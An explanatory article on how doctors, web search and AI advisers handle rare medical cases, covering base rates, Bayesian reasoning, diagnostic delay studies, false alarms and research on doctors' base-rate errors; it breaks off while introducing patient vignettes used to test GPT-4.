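# How AI advisers handle rare cases, from missed diagnoses to false alarms

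## What is a rare case, and what are the two ways to get it wrong?

In medicine, a rare case is a patient whose condition an adviser seldom encounters, either because few people anywhere have it or because it is uncommon in people similar to the patient. The adviser may be a doctor, a web search or a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text from a huge body of writing and can answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Any of them can make two errors with a rare case. Missing means failing to raise a rare possibility that is true or worth checking. Overcalling means giving a rare possibility more weight than the evidence and its frequency support. Advisers in other fields make both errors too, but the errors are best measured in medicine, because registries count how many people have a disease and later tests often show what a given patient had.

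### An example: muscle twitches

An eyelid or calf muscle will sometimes twitch on its own. *A Case Report on a Young Male Taking Methylphenidate With Fasciculations* cites earlier work that found about 70% of healthy people have such twitches at some point in their lives. The usual causes are stress, anxiety, caffeine, nicotine and too little sleep, but twitches can also be an early sign of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

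Years before anyone could ask a chatbot about a twitching calf, White and Horvitz showed in *Cyberchondria* how easily web search could overcall ALS. They typed common symptoms into Live Search, Bing's predecessor, and counted how often the top ten pages mentioned the symptom together with a harmless or a serious cause. Of the three explanations they compared for muscle twitches, ALS accounted for 50% of the mentions, muscle strain 38% and benign twitching 12%. Yet only about 1 American in 55,000 develops ALS in a given year. As White and Horvitz point out, that rate covers everybody and not just people who twitch, so it is not quite the right number to compare with the 50%, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Similarly, brain tumours accounted for 26% of the mentions for headache, while roughly 1 person in 10,000 gets a brain tumour in a year.

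The same study contains an example of the opposite risk. On MSN Health and Fitness, a site that drew on established medical sources, none of the explanations for twitching was ALS. Leaving it out is better for nearly every reader, but it omits a possible diagnosis for the rare reader whose calf is also getting weaker.

Doctors also miss ALS. It is so rare that they often put more common diseases first, according to *Understanding Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, and a definite diagnosis takes 10 to 16 months on average from the first symptoms. The median was 11.7 months among the 1,057 patients in *Use of Common Psychiatric Medications and Risk and Prognosis*. Putting common diseases first is sensible when twitching is the only symptom, but it becomes a mistake if doctors don't revise the ranking when new signs appear. *Characterization of Fasciculation Potentials (FPs) in Amyotrophic Lateral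 Sclerosis (ALS)* explains that twitching points to ALS only when it occurs with steadily weakening limbs, wasting muscles or overactive reflexes, along with signs of nerve damage on an electrical test of the muscles.

### How rare is rare?

The European definition of a rare disease comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), which offers incentives to companies that develop drugs for serious conditions affecting "not more than five in 10 thousand persons", or 50 per 100,000. The United States sets the limit at 200,000 people nationwide, which was about 86 per 100,000 when Congress chose it in 1983, so some diseases count as rare in the United States but not in Europe.

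An adviser needs to know a condition's base rate, or prevalence, which is more specific than a legal label. The base rate is how common the condition is in the group the patient comes from, before anyone knows anything else about the patient. *Pathophysiology, Clinical Heterogeneity, and Therapeutic Advances in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that between 5 and 8 people in 100,000 have ALS at any one time, while about 1 person in 350 will get it at some point in life. Both figures can be right, because half of patients die within two and a half to three and a half years of their first symptoms, so few are alive with the disease on any given day. The first figure is the relevant one for somebody who wants to know whether ALS explains a twitch today. An adviser who used 1 in 350 instead would start with an estimate some 36 to 57 times too high.

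How rare a disease is also depends on the patient's age. New cases of ALS are most frequent between 60 and 79, so for a 25-year-old even 5 in 100,000 is probably too high an estimate. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States, but heart attacks are rare in people under 35. Place can matter just as much, since some infections that are rare in Europe are common elsewhere.

### The long tail

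Rare diseases are the clearest example of a long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orphanet, a European reference database, listed 6,527 rare diseases in July 2025. The paper attributes estimates above 10,000 to counting methods that mix diseases with their subtypes and genetic causes, so that one disease can be counted several times.

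People with rare diseases are harder to count. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up the figures for 3,585 diseases and estimated that they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, at any one time. The true share is probably higher, because they left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, and about a third of the remaining diseases had no usable figure. Lucano and colleagues quote a more recent Orphanet range of 329 to 624 million. The older claim that rare diseases affect 6% to 8% of people comes from American publications that gave no analysis to support it, according to Nguengang Wakap and colleagues.

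A family doctor whose 2,000 patients matched the world average would therefore have between 70 and 118 people with a rare disease, and most likely nobody with ALS. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024), a European survey, found that people with rare diseases waited an average of 4.7 years for the right diagnosis.

Patients are spread very unevenly across the diseases. In the 2019 count, 149 diseases accounted for about 80% of patients, and 390 accounted for more than 98%. Judging by its prevalence, ALS is among the 390. About 85% of the diseases each affect fewer than one person in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 3,135 rarest diseases in its analysis would have 11,743 patients between them in a population of 63 million, an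 average of fewer than four each. The paper applied Orphanet's mostly international rates to South Africa's population rather than counting patients there, so its total of 4.8% is not an independent check on the global estimate.

Because of this skew, how good an adviser is at rare diseases depends on whether we count diseases or patients. An adviser that covered only those 390 diseases would omit nearly nine in ten of the diseases in the 2019 count but still cover more than 98% of the patients.

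### How evidence changes a small probability

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people. In a population of one million, 100 people have it and 999,900 don't. Suppose also that a finding, such as an unusual blood result, appears in 90 of the 100 people with the disease and in 0.9% of everyone else.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 90 | 8,999 | 9,089 |
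| Finding absent | 10 | 990,901 | 990,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the standard vocabulary can be read off this table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged, here 99.1%.
- **The likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the finding is in people with the condition than in people without it. Here it is 90% divided by 0.9%, or 100.
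- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 90 out of 9,089, which is about 1%.

The last number surprises many people. The finding is a hundred times more common in people with the disease, yet 99 out of 100 people with the finding don't have the disease. There are so many more healthy people that the small fraction of them with the finding outnumbers the sick, nearly all of whom have it.

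Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The pretest probability is the probability of the condition before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posttest probability is the probability afterwards. A pretest probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. If the evidence multiplies those odds by 100, they become 100 to 9,999, a posttest probability of just under 1%.

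The posttest odds then serve as the pretest odds for the next piece of evidence. A second finding with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability from 1% to about 50%, but only if it adds information the first finding didn't. Weakness and wasting in the same leg tend to occur together whatever the cause, so an adviser who multiplied their likelihood ratios as though the two were unrelated would overcall.

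The rule also shows why a twitch by itself is such weak evidence of ALS. If 70% of healthy people twitch at some time, then even if everyone with ALS does, the likelihood ratio of ever having twitched is at most 100 divided by 70, or about 1.4. That would raise a base rate of 5 to 8 in 100,000 to 7 to 11 in 100,000. Twitching that goes on for weeks must be less common among healthy people than a passing twitch, so it could be stronger evidence.

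### Base rate, evidence and cost

The weight a rare possibility deserves depends on its base rate, the evidence, and the harm each kind of error would do. These three factors can change independently.

The probability of disease depends on both the base rate and the evidence. The blood result in the table means a probability of 1% in the general population, but about 50% in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the disease. An adviser that has learned how strong a finding is, but does not know which population the patient comes from, can be wrong by a factor of fifty. If the result is normal instead, the probability for someone in the general population drops from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 99,000.

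The harm a mistake would do affects which action a given probability justifies, but it doesn't make the disease any more or less likely. An adviser that raised the disease with all 9,089 people who have the finding would catch 90 cases, miss 10 and alarm 8,999 people for nothing, about a hundred false alarms for each case it caught. That is well worth doing if the next step is a cheap blood test and early treatment saves lives, but clearly not if the next step is surgery and no treatment exists. The action threshold is the probability above which a step does more good than harm, and it can be much lower for mentioning a disease than for treating it.

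Wrongly suspecting ALS leads to fear, appointments and sometimes needles in the muscles, while missing it loses the patient months of a short remaining life. White and Horvitz also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who searched the web about their health, and 39% had at some time worried that symptoms they had noticed themselves meant a serious condition they did not have. Only about one in ten invited employees took part, so worriers may be overrepresented.

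An adviser who separates the probability of a condition from the harm of missing it can say, without contradiction, that the condition is very unlikely and that the patient should be checked for it today. Chest pain in a 30-year-old can call for this answer. An adviser can go wrong by exaggerating the probability to get the patient to act, or by leaving out a dangerous possibility because it is improbable.

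### Scoring an adviser

Doctors usually work with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. The list can include a rare disease without implying that it is likely, as long as the doctor ranks it or states its probability honestly. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predictions turn out to be true. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated adviser gives a 1% chance of some disease, about 1 in 100 has it. Checking this for rare diseases requires a great many patients. Calibration is also not enough on its own, because an adviser that told each of the million people in the example "1 in 10,000" would be perfectly calibrated but would help none of them.

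Researchers often test doctors or AI systems with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. They commonly report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the true diagnosis comes first on the adviser's list, or top-5 accuracy, the share in which it is among the first five. The meaning of these scores depends on which patients the test includes. An adviser that suspects rare diseases in everybody will score well if every vignette describes a patient with a rare disease, and the score will not reveal its overcalling. If the vignettes mirror the general population, an adviser that never mentions the disease in the table will be right about it 99.99% of the time but miss all 100 people who have it.

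## How long do people with rare diseases wait for a diagnosis, and why?

For people who are eventually diagnosed with a rare disease, the typical wait after first symptoms is between nine months and three years, depending on the study. A large minority wait far longer, which raises the averages to between three and six years. Most of that time passes after the patient first sees a doctor. Better advice could save some of it, but patients also wait for appointments and tests, and sometimes for researchers to discover their disease.

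### The Rare Barometer survey

The European average of 4.7 years comes from a 2022 survey by Rare Barometer, the survey programme of EURORDIS, an alliance of rare-disease patient organisations. Patients and their relatives reported when the symptoms began, when they first saw a doctor and when they got a confirmed diagnosis. Faye and colleagues analysed the answers of 6,507 people in 41 European countries, who had 1,675 diseases between them. Half got their diagnosis within nine months of the first symptoms, but a quarter waited more than five years. On average, patients first saw a doctor after about five months and then waited another 4.3 years for a diagnosis. For 56%, the diagnosis came more than six months after first seeing a doctor.

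The survey also looked for factors associated with a long wait. It sorted the waits into three bands (under one year, one to under five years, and five years or more) and calculated odds ratios. Here an odds ratio is the odds of a longer wait in one group divided by the odds in another, adjusted for the other factors.

| Group | Compared with | Average wait in the two groups | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
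| Symptoms began at 2–9 | Began at 50 or later | 8.8 and 0.6 years | 3.10 |
| Symptoms began at 10–19 | Began at 50 or later | 10.4 and 0.6 years | 4.74 |
| Female | Male | 5.4 and 3.7 years | 1.22 |
| Misdiagnosed at least once | Never misdiagnosed | 5.6 and 2.2 years | 2.42 |
| Saw 8 or more professionals | Saw none or one | 9.6 and 2.5 years | 5.06 |

These ratios don't show what causes the delay. Somebody who searches for ten years has time to see eight doctors, so the largest ratio in the table may mostly be an effect of the delay. The same analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.55 for having had a genetic test, but that isn't a reason for patients to avoid genetic tests. Misdiagnosis is a more plausible cause because a wrong diagnosis can end the search, but a long search also gives doctors more chances to misdiagnose. The survey's definition of misdiagnosis was also broad, so the 73% of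 respondents who reported one include people whose doctors neglected their symptoms or considered them psychological.

Age at first symptoms is different, since a delay in diagnosis can't change it. Adults may be slow to believe that a teenager is seriously ill, and teenagers may be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. But part of the age gap comes from who lives long enough to be surveyed. Someone who fell ill at 12 could wait decades for a diagnosis and still appear in such a survey, whereas someone who fell ill at 65 and would have needed 20 years for a diagnosis probably never will.

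The analysis also leaves out anyone who is still waiting for a diagnosis. That may explain why the average wait was only 3.1 years in eastern, central and southern Europe but 5.4 years in the north. Faye and colleagues suggest that patients in countries with less money for health care may get their diagnosis either quickly or not at all. This omission also weakens the survey's finding that people with the rarest diseases waited no longer than the others, because the rarest diseases may be the ones that doctors never identify. Most respondents came through patient organisations and social media, and many had to remember dates from long ago.

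### Are the waits getting shorter?

*Diagnostic delay in rare diseases* (Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues, 2022) used Spain's national registry of rare-disease patients, whose staff verify each diagnosis against medical reports rather than relying on patients' word, as a survey must. The 3,304 people in the study waited an average of 6.18 years for a diagnosis, with a median of 2 years. Of these, 56.4% waited more than a year, which the study counts as a delay. The one-year limit comes from the International Rare Diseases Research Consortium, which counts from the first medical visit. The Spanish study counted from the first symptom, so its standard is stricter.

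Studies elsewhere report similar delays. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports an average of 3.4 years among 7,909 Italian patients. *Rare diseases in Brazil* (De Oliveira, Broch and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.21 years and a median of 2.94 among 5,984 patients. The Brazilian study excluded people whose disease was found by prenatal or newborn screening, while the Spanish study counted patients diagnosed before any symptoms as having waited zero years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Delays vary much more between diseases than between countries. In Brazil the average ranged from 2 years for achondroplasia, a form of short stature that is usually visible early, to 16.4 years for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling. For ALS it was just under 3 years.

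Waits in Spain seem to have become much shorter. Among patients whose symptoms began before 1980, 74% waited more than a year for a diagnosis, compared with 65% of those who fell ill in the 1990s and 40% of those who fell ill from 2010 onwards. Benito-Lozano and colleagues warn that the steepest part of the fall, after 2018, is unreliable because the data exclude people who fell ill recently and haven't been diagnosed yet.

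The same problem affects earlier years. About 21% of all patients in the study waited more than ten years, but the data end in January 2022, so they can't include anyone who fell ill in 2015 and waited that long. If we remove the patients with such long waits from the whole group, the share waiting more than a year drops from 56% to 45%, although nobody was diagnosed any sooner. Much of the apparent improvement since 2010 could therefore be an artefact. The earlier fall from 74% to 65% is easier to believe, because even people who fell ill in the late 1990s had more than 20 years to get a diagnosis.

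Grouping patients by year of diagnosis gives the opposite trend. In the Rare Barometer data, the average wait rose from 2.5 years for diagnoses before 2000 to 5.5 years for diagnoses between 2015 and 2019. A new genetic test can raise the average by letting doctors diagnose patients who have waited decades. An AI adviser that solved many old cases would also raise it, so the average wait is a poor measure of whether diagnosis is improving.

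### Pompe disease: 2.5 months or 12 years

People with Pompe disease lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar, which builds up in their muscles and damages them. About 1 person in 40,000 has the disease. Lagler, Moder and colleagues (2019), in *Extent, impact, and predictors of diagnostic delay in Pompe disease*, surveyed 32 patients or their parents at six centres in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The median wait for a diagnosis was 2.5 months when symptoms began in the first year of life and 12 years when they began later.

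The early signs explain much of the difference. Affected babies are limp, suck and cry weakly, and can soon develop heart failure. Older patients start with weak hips and legs, worse performance in sports and difficulty with everyday life, all of which have many causes that are more common. In the previous section's terms, the babies' symptoms have a high likelihood ratio and the older patients' symptoms have a low one. Eleven of the 32 patients had first received a wrong or vague diagnosis, such as degenerative back disease or depression.

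Lagler and colleagues had suspected that patients' descriptions of their symptoms might mislead doctors, but these largely matched the experts' accounts. Referral seemed to matter more. The median wait was 112 months for the 12 patients whose first doctor sent them straight to an expert centre, and 178 months for the 20 who saw several other professionals first. Direct referral was associated with a shorter wait even when the referring doctor had the wrong diagnosis or none. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is tiny and doctors probably refer the clearest cases soonest. Several of the researchers had also received fees from Sanofi Genzyme, which sells a treatment for Pompe disease.

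### Where the time goes

*Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* (Benito-Lozano, Arias-Merino and colleagues, 2022), a second Spanish study, breaks the wait into stages. It compares 699 people diagnosed more than a year after their first medical visit with 517 diagnosed within a year. The table shows how many in each group spent more than six months at a given stage.

| Stage | Slow diagnosis | Quick diagnosis | Share of slow diagnoses attributed to this wait |
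|---|---|---|---|
| First symptom to first visit | 28% | 18% | 12.6% |
| First visit to referral | 39% | 9% | 30.2% |
| Referral to specialist appointment | 26% | 6% | 21.4% |

The last column gives the estimated share of slow diagnoses that would disappear if nobody spent more than six months at that stage. The three shares overlap, so they can't be added up. The estimate also assumes that the wait itself causes the slow diagnosis. For the two later stages that assumption is partly true by definition, since a patient who waits a year for a referral has already gone a year without a diagnosis. The dates aren't fully reliable either. Fourteen people in the quick group reported waiting more than a year for a referral, which is possible only if they were diagnosed before the referral or misremembered.

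Advice to the public could shorten the first stage, before people see a doctor, by helping them recognise that a symptom needs medical attention. But in the Rare Barometer survey, this stage took only about five months of the average 4.7-year wait, so even perfect advice would leave most of the wait unchanged.

The wait for a referral is a more promising target for AI advisers. None of these studies records when a doctor first suspected a rare disease, so the referral has to serve as a proxy. A family doctor has to notice that the common explanations no longer fit, and an AI adviser could help them notice. If the Pompe results hold more widely, the adviser would only need to recognise that the patient should see a specialist, without naming the right disease. Advice can do much less to shorten the wait for the appointment, which depends on how many specialists there are and would grow if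 an adviser sent many more people to the same clinics.

The Spanish table leaves out the time between the first specialist appointment and the diagnosis. Willmen, Willmen and colleagues (2023), in *Rare diseases*, studied the records of 78 patients at a clinic in Hannover for rare inflammatory diseases that affect the kidneys. On average, the patients took 1,546 days to reach the clinic's expert, who then needed 55 days to confirm the diagnosis. Thirty-one patients had undergone the decisive tests before they arrived, but nobody had interpreted the results correctly, so better advice could have helped them without any new test. Another 29 got their diagnosis only through the expert's own investigations. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the clinic's advantage, because the study included only patients with a definite diagnosis and the expert could start from years of other doctors' records.

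Even expert centres cannot diagnose many patients. *The cost of the diagnostic odyssey of patients with suspected rare diseases* (Glaubitz, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 1,243 people whom doctors had referred to nine German centres, 70.9% left the project without a diagnosis. *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* reports that doctors in the same project sequenced the protein-coding genes of 1,577 patients and found a genetic cause in 32%. The researchers also discovered 34 new links between genetic changes and patients' symptoms. No adviser could have known of those links when the patients first fell ill, but AI reanalysis of stored data may solve some of the remaining cases as knowledge grows.

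### People who did not have the rare disease

Studies of diagnostic delay include only people who turned out to have a rare disease, so they can't contain any false alarms. This can make doctors' caution look worse than it is. In the Rare Barometer survey, 781 people had a genetic test although their doctors had hesitated to order one, and 90% of them turned out to have a genetic condition. This doesn't show that doctors are nearly always wrong to hesitate, because everyone in the analysis had a rare disease, and about two-thirds of those diseases were genetic. The analysis didn't include people whose tests found nothing and who had no rare disease.

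Nobody seems to have an overall count of how many people doctors investigate or treat for a rare disease they don't have. The evidence comes from a few places where somebody followed up everyone suspected of having a rare disease.

Newborn screening can spare people with Pompe disease a 12-year search for a diagnosis, but it also produces false alarms. Illinois screened 684,290 babies and 395 tested positive, according to *Newborn Screening for Pompe Disease in Illinois*. Only 29 of the 395 had the disease, a positive predictive value of about 7%, and 234 had normal enzyme activity. *Lessons Learned from Pompe Disease Newborn Screening and Follow-up* reports a positive predictive value of 17% in Missouri. Of the 29 Illinois babies with the disease, 26 had the late-onset form, so their parents may have learned of it decades before the first symptom.

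Referral centres also report how many of their patients get a diagnosis. Choukair, Hauck and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated clinical pathway for diagnosis, treatment and care of rare diseases*, followed 587 people in Germany who had a presumed rare disease, some of them after a positive newborn screen. Doctors confirmed a diagnosis in 369 of them, or 63%. Under the study's procedure, the remaining cases could be either false positives or unsolved. Among adults who arrive without a diagnosis, many of those who get one turn out not to have a rare disease. *Psychological distress of adult patients* cites a study of ten centres in which 521 of 2,033 patients got a diagnosis. Of these diagnoses, 60% were rare diseases, 23% common diseases and 17% psychosomatic conditions.

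A few researchers have also counted patients who were wrongly diagnosed with a rare disease. Autoimmune encephalitis is a rare inflammation of the brain caused by the immune system. Flanagan, Geschwind and colleagues (2022), in *Autoimmune Encephalitis Misdiagnosis in Adults*, found 107 adults at six specialist centres who had received this diagnosis wrongly. At the four centres that also counted their correct diagnoses, 86 of 372 diagnoses were wrong, or nearly one in four. Of the 107 patients, 84 had treatment to suppress or alter their immune system, and 17 of those had documented adverse reactions. Ten turned out to have a tumour. A major reason for the mistakes was that doctors read too much into antibodies that also occur in people without the disease, much like the blood result in the previous section's example.

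Greater awareness of a rare disease can increase both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Damman, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative diagnoses in patients referred to neuroimmunology for autoimmune encephalitis evaluation*, link growing awareness of the disease to more misdiagnosis and more self-referrals. Of 119 people who came to their Cleveland clinic with suspected autoimmune encephalitis or a positive antibody test, 60 had something else, including 16 of the 19 who had referred themselves. Finding the disease in about half of referrals is still a good yield when treatment can help, and investigating someone is less harmful than treating them for the wrong disease.

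Research on some diseases concentrates on false positives. According to *CIDP mimics*, most studies of misdiagnosis in chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP), a rare nerve disease, have looked at patients who were diagnosed with it but did not have it.

A British pilot of one tool showed signs of both missed diagnoses and false alarms. In *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) tested their company's program, MendelScan, which searches family doctors' records for patterns that suggest any of 76 rare diseases. It flagged 227 of 68,705 patients. After the company's doctors reviewed the flags, 36 reports went to family doctors, who considered nine worth investigating. By publication, tests had come back negative for four of the nine and confirmed none, and the other five results were pending or unavailable. Of the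 152 patients already diagnosed with one of the 76 diseases, the program flagged only 18 for the disease they had. That may understate its ability to find new cases, because doctors may record a diagnosed patient's disease and not the symptoms that the program looks for.

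## Do doctors misjudge base rates?

Doctors often misjudge base rates, at least when researchers ask them for numbers. Most doctors who are told a disease's base rate and a test's accuracy greatly overestimate the chance that somebody who tests positive is ill. They also tend to overestimate how likely a disease is before any test. Psychologists disagree about why, and about how well answers to a questionnaire reflect the way doctors treat patients. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and drop a rare diagnosis that the evidence supports.

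### A positive test for a 1-in-1,000 disease

The debate about doctors and base rates often starts from a question that Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published in 1978. They got answers from 20 senior doctors, 20 junior doctors and 20 fourth-year medical students in the hallways of four Harvard Medical School teaching hospitals. They asked about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false positive rate of 5%. If somebody tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

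The answer is about 2%. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and one of them has the disease. We can assume the test detects that case, since the question gives no rate for missed cases. Of the other 999 people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. Only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is therefore sick, which is just under 2%. If the test sometimes missed the disease, the figure would be even lower.

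Only 11 of the 60 people gave this answer, as Boumans (2007) recounts in *Battle in the Planning Office*. The most common answer was 95%, which 27 people gave, and the average was 55.9%.

David Eddy reported a similar result in 1982. He asked doctors to estimate the chance of cancer in a woman whose breast lump had a 1% chance of being cancerous before her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) came back positive. The mammogram detects 79.2% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of harmless lumps, so the correct answer is 7.7%. About 95 of every 100 doctors in Eddy's informal sample estimated around 75%.

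When Eddy asked these doctors about their answers, they said they had assumed that the chance of cancer given a positive mammogram (the test's positive predictive value) was about the same as the chance of a positive mammogram given cancer (its sensitivity). The two can be very different for a rare disease, as they are for muscle twitches and ALS. Eddy found the same mistake in the medical literature on mammography, so some doctors may have learned it from their reading.

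### Kahneman and Tversky on base-rate neglect

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already described a more general version of this mistake, base-rate neglect, in the early 1970s. People who make it give too little weight to how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one of their experiments, participants learned that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, read a short description of him, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. They relied mostly on whether he sounded like one. A doctor who reasoned this way would suspect a rare disease whenever a patient's symptoms matched the textbook description, even if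 very few people have the disease.

Some psychologists drew strong conclusions from such experiments. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1972 that man, in evaluating evidence, "is not Bayesian at all", meaning that people don't even approximately follow Bayes' rule. By 1980 Maya Bar-Hillel was calling the robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy "matters of established fact". Tversky and Kahneman thought expertise offered limited protection, because experienced researchers made the same mistakes when they relied on intuition. In their view, everyday experience doesn't teach people statistical principles because people don't sort their experiences in a way that would reveal them. To learn a test's positive predictive value from practice, for instance, a doctor would have to track everyone who tested positive and count how many were ill.

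More than three decades of further medical education seem to have made little difference. Manrai and colleagues repeated the Casscells question in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The share of correct answers was 23%, compared with 18% in 1978, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The most common answer was again 95%, given by 27 people in both studies, as Greenspun (2015) notes in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*.

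### Counting people instead of using percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that these experiments had mainly shown how badly people handle percentages. People have used percentages widely only since the 19th century, but they have always been able to count cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten of them had a certain disease, and eight of those ten had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 people without the disease. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor needs to compare only two numbers, the 8 people who had the symptom and the disease and the 95 who had the symptom without the disease. She doesn't have to remember the base rate, because her counts already reflect it.

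Researchers call such counts natural frequencies. The counts come from dividing up one whole population, so each count still reflects how rare the disease is. The table shows a version of Eddy's problem, adapted to routine screening, in both forms.

| | In percentages | In natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women with breast cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 |
| Positive mammogram if she has cancer | 80% | 8 of the 10 |
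| Positive mammogram if she does not | 9.6% | 95 of the 990 |
| Question | How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer? | How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer? |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |
| Answer | 7.8% | 8 of 103, or 7.8% |

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on every problem twice, in different versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were percentages and 46% when they were natural frequencies. When the problems supplied partly combined figures, such as the total number of women with a positive mammogram, students solved 28% with percentages and 50% with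 natural frequencies.

The benefit came from the counts themselves. In a second experiment, 15 students in Konstanz worked on problems worded in one of two ways: 1% of women have a disease, or a woman has a 1% probability of having it. The students found a correct method about equally often, in 60 of 540 attempts with the first wording and 66 of 540 with the second.

Neglect of base rates alone also doesn't explain the students' mistakes. Their most common wrong method was to multiply the base rate by the test's sensitivity and stop there. For the mammogram this gives 1% × 80%, or 0.8%, about a tenth of the right answer. Students who did this used the base rate but ignored the false alarms, so they underestimated the risk.

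Natural frequencies help doctors too. *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* reports that only 21% of 150 gynaecologists understood what a positive mammogram meant before a one-hour lecture by Gigerenzer, compared with 87% afterwards. Gigerenzer gives no figure for how many still understood it months later. He also found that German doctors' estimates of the chance of cancer after the same positive mammogram ranged from 1% to 90%, so a patient's idea of her risk could depend largely on which doctor she saw.

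But the improvement doesn't show that doctors had no problem to begin with, as the commentary *Physicians neglect base rates, and it matters* (1996) points out. It cites a study in which physicians ignored the base rate while reasoning about a realistic case. Half of the Salzburg students' answers were still wrong in the easiest version, and doctors don't get a table of counts with real patients. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sensibly welcomes Gigerenzer's programme of work but not his attempt to refute the earlier findings.

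### Which base rate should a doctor use?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, a critical review of the literature, Koehler (1996) concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. He found that they rely on base rates more when they have learned them through experience, when the problem can be put in terms of counts, and when the base rate is more informative than what they know about the individual. In his reply to critics, Koehler proposed that researchers stop arguing over a general fallacy and study the conditions under which people give base rates more or less weight.

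Some evidence from doctors supports him. Rottman and colleagues asked residents (doctors in specialist training) how common various diseases were. Individual residents' judgments correlated with the true figures at between 0.41 and 0.82, according to the Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI*. Their diagnoses were also sensitive to base rates. But a correlation measures whether doctors put diseases in roughly the right order, not whether their numbers are right. A doctor who thought every disease was 20 times as common as it is would have a perfect correlation of 1.

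Koehler objects more fundamentally that experiments supply a base rate that is true by definition, whereas base rates in practice are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer describes needing an HIV test for an American green card and working out, on the drive to the consulate, what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, the test detected 99% of infections, and 0.5% of uninfected men tested positive. Among 10,000 men, two infected men and about 50 uninfected men would test positive, so a positive result would mean a 4% chance of infection.

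Then he wondered whether "German men" was the right group, since he also belonged to other groups with different infection rates. This is the reference-class problem. The answer would have been about 28% for a group in which the virus was ten times as common, and about 0.4% for one in which it was ten times as rare. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group to use.

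The Casscells question has the same problem. Doctors don't test people at random, as John Wendell pointed out in a 1992 comment that Boumans quotes. They usually test people who already seem likely to be ill, and by a textbook rule, a test is most informative when the pretest probability is between 40% and 60%. At a pretest probability of 50%, the common answer of 95% would be right. Boumans therefore suggests that doctors have learned to read a test's accuracy as its predictive value because this works well enough for the patients they normally test. Richard Seymann, a statistician, replied that the question states the prevalence, so anyone who assumes 50% ignores vital information.

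Boumans's explanation works less well for Eddy's doctors. With a pretest probability of 40% to 60%, a positive mammogram would mean an 85% to 92% chance of cancer, but the doctors estimated about 75%. Their estimate is closer to the test's sensitivity of 79%, which fits what they told Eddy about their reasoning. The explanation also doesn't justify using the shortcut in screening, where most of the people tested are healthy.

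### Estimates for realistic patients

If doctors answer badly because the questions are artificial, they should do better with ordinary patients. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They invited 723 primary care practitioners in seven American states and Washington, DC, and 553 completed the survey: 290 residents, 202 fully trained doctors and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

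The survey described four patients, whom researchers later also presented to the language model GPT-4:

- A 35-year-old woman who smokes has had a cough with phlegm, fever and worsening breathlessness for five days, and her breathing sounds faint low on the right side. She may have pneumonia, and the test is a chest X-ray.
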